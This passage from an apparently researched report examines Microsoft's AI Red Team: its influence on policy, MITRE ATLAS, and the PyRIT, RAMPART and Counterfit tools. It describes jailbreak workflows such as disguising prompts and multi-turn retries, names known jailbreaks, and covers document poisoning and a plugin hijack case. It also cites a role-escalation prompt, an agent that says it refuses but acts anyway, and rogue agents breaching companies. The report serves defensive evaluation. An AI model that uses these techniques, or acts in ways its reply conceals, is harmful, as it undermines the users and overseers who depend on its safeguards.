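While the executive order was still in force, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was using a different definition. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, which never mentions Microsoft, set out the agency's position in November 2024. It defined red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It classed red teaming as part of TEVV, the government's umbrella term for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and classed TEVV for AI as part of the testing that the government has applied to software for over forty years.

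Taken literally, their definition would exclude most of what the Microsoft AI Red Team does, because the team works for the company whose products it attacks. Its tests of OpenAI's models might qualify, although Microsoft sells those models too. Neither the executive order nor the Forum had a rule excluding in-house teams.

They also disagree with Microsoft about how unusual AI is. Microsoft stresses that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and that harm can occur without an attacker. Spring and Bawa reply that neither problem is new:

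- Software could already injure people. In 1986 a flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are hard to reproduce.
- Software already had to cope with surprises. A car's automatic brakes must work on slick roads and when a pedestrian steps out.
- Software was already unpredictable. In 2021 a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, meant that changing a byte or so of input could hand an attacker the whole machine. And by Rice's theorem, no general method can prove in advance how an arbitrary program will behave.

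All this is true, and it usefully corrects the view that AI testers have nothing to learn from other engineers, but it is a less convincing argument for using the same methods. An engineer who finds a race condition knows which order is correct and can enforce it, but nobody has a complete specification of what a chatbot should tell a grieving user, so testers have much less to check its answers against. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs its own tools and benchmarks, but they oppose a second testing process running alongside the first. Microsoft has something rather like that, with one red team for AI and another for conventional security.

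Microsoft's own evidence partly supports them, since its AI Red Team found an ordinary software fault, the outdated video component. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance with universities, independent researchers and regional experts, which brings it nearer to third-party testing. But Microsoft runs the alliance, so its members are less independent than an outside evaluator would be.

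Microsoft has worked directly with CISA. In November 2023 CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidelines for secure AI development, which list Microsoft as a contributor, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The guidelines advise developers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming. This is documented influence by this report's standard, though the list doesn't show what each company contributed. The guidelines don't cover safety or fairness testing, so they don't include Microsoft's practice of combining those tests with security testing. In June 2024 Microsoft hosted CISA's first exercise on AI security incidents at its offices in Virginia. Participants practiced responding to an attack rather than looking for weaknesses in advance.

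### Agreements and laws in 2026

The strongest link between the AI Red Team and a government came in May 2026, when Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests advanced models, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will develop shared frameworks, data and procedures for adversarial testing, so that different testers can repeat each other's work. Microsoft says this work builds on the AI Red Team's research and tools for detecting compromised models at scale. If NIST adopts the results, there will be documented evidence that Microsoft helped write the government's methods.

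The only evidence so far is Microsoft's announcement, which describes plans. The British agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations, with no mention of the AI Red Team. Microsoft also says that the two governments have national security expertise that it lacks, so it expects to learn from them as well as teach them. Both governments had begun work on AI testing before these agreements. The UK institute had published evaluations of advanced models two years before the announcement, and the American one had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

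Other pressures have moved policy faster. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The following month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". If officials extended the same review to Microsoft, its British agreement could become harder to carry out.

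Legislators have mostly avoided the term "red teaming". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out and document "adversarial testing", and an annex lists red teaming as an example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors, but lets them choose the tests. Both laws focus mainly on what a powerful model could do, so a company could comply with either without attacking a finished product the way Microsoft's team does.

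## Who uses Microsoft's tools, training and research funding?

Since 2020 Microsoft has given away a catalogue of attacks, several testing tools, a video course and research money. The catalogue is the most widely used of these, but under MITRE's name.

### From a threat matrix to MITRE ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. It is a table of the ways people attack machine learning systems. Each column covers a tactic, or stage of an attack, and lists the techniques used in it. Microsoft and MITRE kept the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's table for ordinary intrusions, so that security analysts who already used it would not have to learn a new one.

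They filled the table with attacks they had found to work against machine learning systems in commercial use. Microsoft also observed that people usually steal a model as a step toward something else, because a copy helps them work out which inputs will fool the original. It added that attackers combine these techniques with phishing and other ordinary methods, a point that anticipates the AI Red Team's later advice to test whole systems.

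Siva Kumar was closely involved in the matrix. MITRE identifies him as principal lead of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, which was already testing the company's important machine learning systems. The matrix is therefore part of the AI Red Team's early history, although it does not carry the team's present name.

In 2021 Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined the project for a second version, called MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to MITRE's changelog, that version had 30 techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. By November 2025 ATLAS had grown to 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to the security company Vectra AI's guide *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Microsoft helped MITRE add attacks on generative AI. One case study behind these additions describes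 how a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history.

Security companies now use ATLAS as a common vocabulary. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* recommends it as a foundation for threat modelling, red teaming and governance. MITRE counts well over 100 government, academic and industry organisations as collaborators. A MITRE fact sheet quotes Microsoft's praise for ATLAS as "the de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals.

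Microsoft's influence through ATLAS is documented and widespread, but it is limited to how people describe attacks. ATLAS does not specify how to run a red team, so a company can label its findings with ATLAS terms and still test however it likes. MITRE also deserves much of the credit, since the layout and most of the original tactics came from its own earlier work.

### Counterfit, PyRIT and RAMPART

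In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for attacking machine learning models automatically. It worked on models hosted anywhere, and testers could use it without understanding a model's inner workings. A security researcher at Airbus welcomed the release, and that December Microsoft reported that the tool had been "heavily downloaded".

Counterfit may not have kept its following. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, reviews five open-source tools for attacking predictive models such as image classifiers, but Counterfit is not among them. The most popular of the five, with about 4,900 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, began at IBM.

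PyRIT, which Microsoft released in February 2024, is for generative models. It consists of interchangeable parts, and in Microsoft's documentation an attack runs roughly like this:

1. The tester chooses a goal, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and a strategy for reaching it.
2. A dataset supplies the first prompt.
3. Converters disguise the prompt, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or laying the text over an image. The tester can stack several converters.
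4. PyRIT sends the result to the target. This is usually a language model, but it can be a storage account, where a poisoned document waits for another AI system to read it.
5. A scorer, which may itself be a language model, checks the reply. It can give a yes or no on whether the attack reached its goal, or a rating on a scale.
6. If the attack failed, a multi-turn strategy uses the reply to write a new prompt and tries again. PyRIT keeps a record of the whole exchange.

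PyRIT mainly helps testers by sending more prompts than they could by hand. A person can try a few dozen in an afternoon, while PyRIT can send thousands, which also lets testers estimate how often a failure occurs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's own team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation.

The strategies in PyRIT come from many sources. They include Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft publicised, Anthropic's many-shot jailbreak, and Tree of Attacks, a method from a 2023 research paper. A company that uses PyRIT may therefore be learning as much from Anthropic as from Microsoft.

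PyRIT suits specialists who attack a system after others have built it. In May 2026 the AI Red Team released RAMPART, which lets engineers do some of this work while they are still building the system. Microsoft announced it in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), along with Clarity, a tool for reviewing designs. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development*, RAMPART is built on PyRIT but lets engineers write attacks in pytest, a standard framework for testing Python code. The tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the software. If a red team finds a flaw, the engineers can write a test that detects whether a later change brings it back.

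RAMPART also accounts for variation in an AI agent's behavior by letting a team require it to behave safely in a set share of repeated runs. So far its coverage is most mature for attacks hidden in material an agent reads, such as emails and support tickets. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used both tools internally before releasing them.

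### PyRIT outside Microsoft

Some organizations outside Microsoft have adopted PyRIT. In January 2026 Databricks, a data and AI company, released BlackIce, a package of 14 AI security tools that includes PyRIT. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a joint project with OWASP AI Exchange. The project's testers set up PyRIT with OpenAI models as targets, and chose it partly because of its "extensive use by Microsoft and other model developers". This would be the best evidence of influence on Microsoft's competitors if the testers had named the other developers. NIST's catalogue of attacks also lists PyRIT, but that does not show that any government agency uses it.

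The evaluators rated PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for the core work of sending prompts, scoring replies and keeping records, 80% for testing AI agents through prompts, and 40% for checking what an agent does. One of their sample scripts shows why the last figure is low. It tells a GPT-4 model that the user is now an administrator, asks for privileged operations over up to five turns, and scores whether the model refuses. PyRIT receives only the text of the reply. If an agent refused in its reply but changed the permissions anyway, PyRIT would record a success for the defence. RAMPART may narrow this gap, since its tests can check observable outcomes.

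The evaluators also found PyRIT hard for beginners. Users have to choose the attack strategy and the models that write and score the attacks, and many models refuse to write attack prompts at all. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls PyRIT comprehensive but objects that testers spend their time assembling workflows instead of probing the target. The paper promotes a competing agent, available through the security company Dreadnode, that takes instructions in plain English. Promoting a competing product is a reason to stress PyRIT's difficulty, but the evaluators, who had no such product to promote, reached much the same view.

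Outsiders can and do contribute to PyRIT, but Microsoft's own people still do most of the development. Around mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pyrit*, a page of statistics on the project, listed 75 people who had contributed code, four of them with academic email addresses. The five most active made 390 of the 608 changes, or 64%, and all five appear to have co-written Microsoft's paper on the tool. OWASP AI Exchange had counted more than 125 contributors in December 2024, presumably by a looser definition.

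PyRIT's closest rival is garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models. In December 2024 garak had about 3,500 GitHub stars and PyRIT about 2,000, though other developers had made more copies of PyRIT. OWASP AI Exchange credited both with covering the same two threats, direct prompt injection and inputs that make a model perform its task wrongly, but did not rank them. Stars show interest rather than use, so the tools that companies build into their own products are better evidence of use.

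Red Hat, the business software company, uses NVIDIA's garak in its harness for jailbreaking models, a preview feature in Red Hat AI 3.4. The same product line uses another NVIDIA tool, NeMo Guardrails, to block harmful outputs. Red Hat may have chosen garak because the two tools fit together, not because it found PyRIT worse. Microsoft has similarly built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for AI developers. Many companies may end up using whichever tool comes with the platform they already pay for.

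### Courses and talks

Microsoft's specialists were teaching their approach well before they published the hundred-product paper in January 2025. On 18 October 2023, Siva Kumar gave a talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (Stanford HAI, 2023), in which he drew eight lessons from Microsoft case studies. The paper also has eight lessons, though they may not be the same ones. Because people outside Microsoft could hear the team's thinking 15 months before the paper came out, it is harder to rule out influence on documents from 2024 that do not mention Microsoft. Stanford's listing links to a recording but gives no attendance figure.

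In August 2025 the AI Red Team released "AI Red Teaming 101", a free online course in ten episodes for security professionals and developers. It explains how generative AI works, what prompt injection is and how to defend against it. The team also offered training to bug hunters in Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest* (2025), a competition with up to $5 million in rewards for finding flaws in Microsoft's cloud and AI products. The hunters could also use those skills elsewhere.

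Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company's responsible AI training and knowledge-sharing reached more than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in a year. This total covers several Microsoft teams, so it doesn't show how many people the AI Red Team taught. It also counts only people reached, not whether they changed how they work. A developer can watch all ten training episodes and go back to testing software as before, and a company that already had a red team may have sent its staff out of curiosity. Microsoft's figures include no evidence of changed practice, such as a company's test plans from before and after the course.

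### Money for university labs

On 27 July 2026 the AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, with gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Two universities have reported the size of their gifts. NYU received $25,000 for its Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026), and the University of Washington received the same amount for Emily Tseng's lab (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If the other 16 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft had funded academic work before, including through a $300,000 call for research on AI security that it mentioned in 2020.

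Some of the labs study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The alliance's second part is the network of outside specialists, who will join Microsoft's own red teaming.

Microsoft and both universities describe the gifts as unrestricted, meaning that the labs owe Microsoft no particular results and need not do research that serves its products. NYU's group will put the money towards its existing research on the long-term risks of highly capable models, so Microsoft seems to be supporting work that the group had already chosen. The sum is also small. It would probably not cover one doctoral student for a year at an American university, and a lab that lost it could carry on.

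Even without conditions, the gifts create a potential conflict of interest, because Microsoft is paying people who may later have to judge its products. Microsoft chose the labs, and a lab that hopes for another gift, or for a place in the specialist network, has a reason to treat the company leniently. Tseng had recently finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to its AI safety work. Such moves are common in the field and are not evidence of favouritism, but they mean some recipients know their funder well. Microsoft also cites the alliance in its transparency report as part of its responsible AI work, so it gains some credit whatever the labs find.

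$25,000 with no conditions is unlikely to bias a lab's conclusions, though larger or regular gifts would be more worrying. A good test will be whether Microsoft again funds a lab that has published something embarrassing about the company. The gifts are only four months old, so it is too early to credit Microsoft with influence on the labs' methods.

### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Free tools and courses can spread poor practices as easily as good ones. Majumdar and colleagues object that the field mostly looks for flaws in models. They want red teamers to work through seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. The red team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement what happens to stored data and to the people who relied on the system. Policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists would work alongside engineers.

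Their criticism that many approaches focus too narrowly on models and neglect systems in use does not fit Microsoft's published method, which also covers the software around a model. They cite Microsoft's hundred-product paper as the source for this criticism. They also object to companies that test only what they have already built, and cite Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

That second objection does apply to Microsoft, though. Its red team starts from what a system can do and where people will use it, and by then someone has usually decided to build it. Clarity, the design tool that Microsoft released with RAMPART, partly addresses this. Before writing any code, engineers work through questions about the problem, the possible solutions and how each could fail. Several AI "thinkers" raise objections from angles such as security and human factors. But the engineers are still reviewing their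 own project. Majumdar and colleagues want people from other professions involved, who may be more willing to say that the project is a bad idea.

Microsoft could reasonably reply that a red team that also reviewed business plans and data retention would have less time to attack systems, and that other staff already do those reviews. The proposal is broad enough to cover much of what companies call risk management.

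The criticism applies much more to PyRIT than to the team that made it. PyRIT sends prompts and scores replies, but it does not test for network intrusion or ways around a login, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out. It would probably have missed the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found. A company that uses only PyRIT will mainly be testing the model, which Microsoft's specialists advise against.
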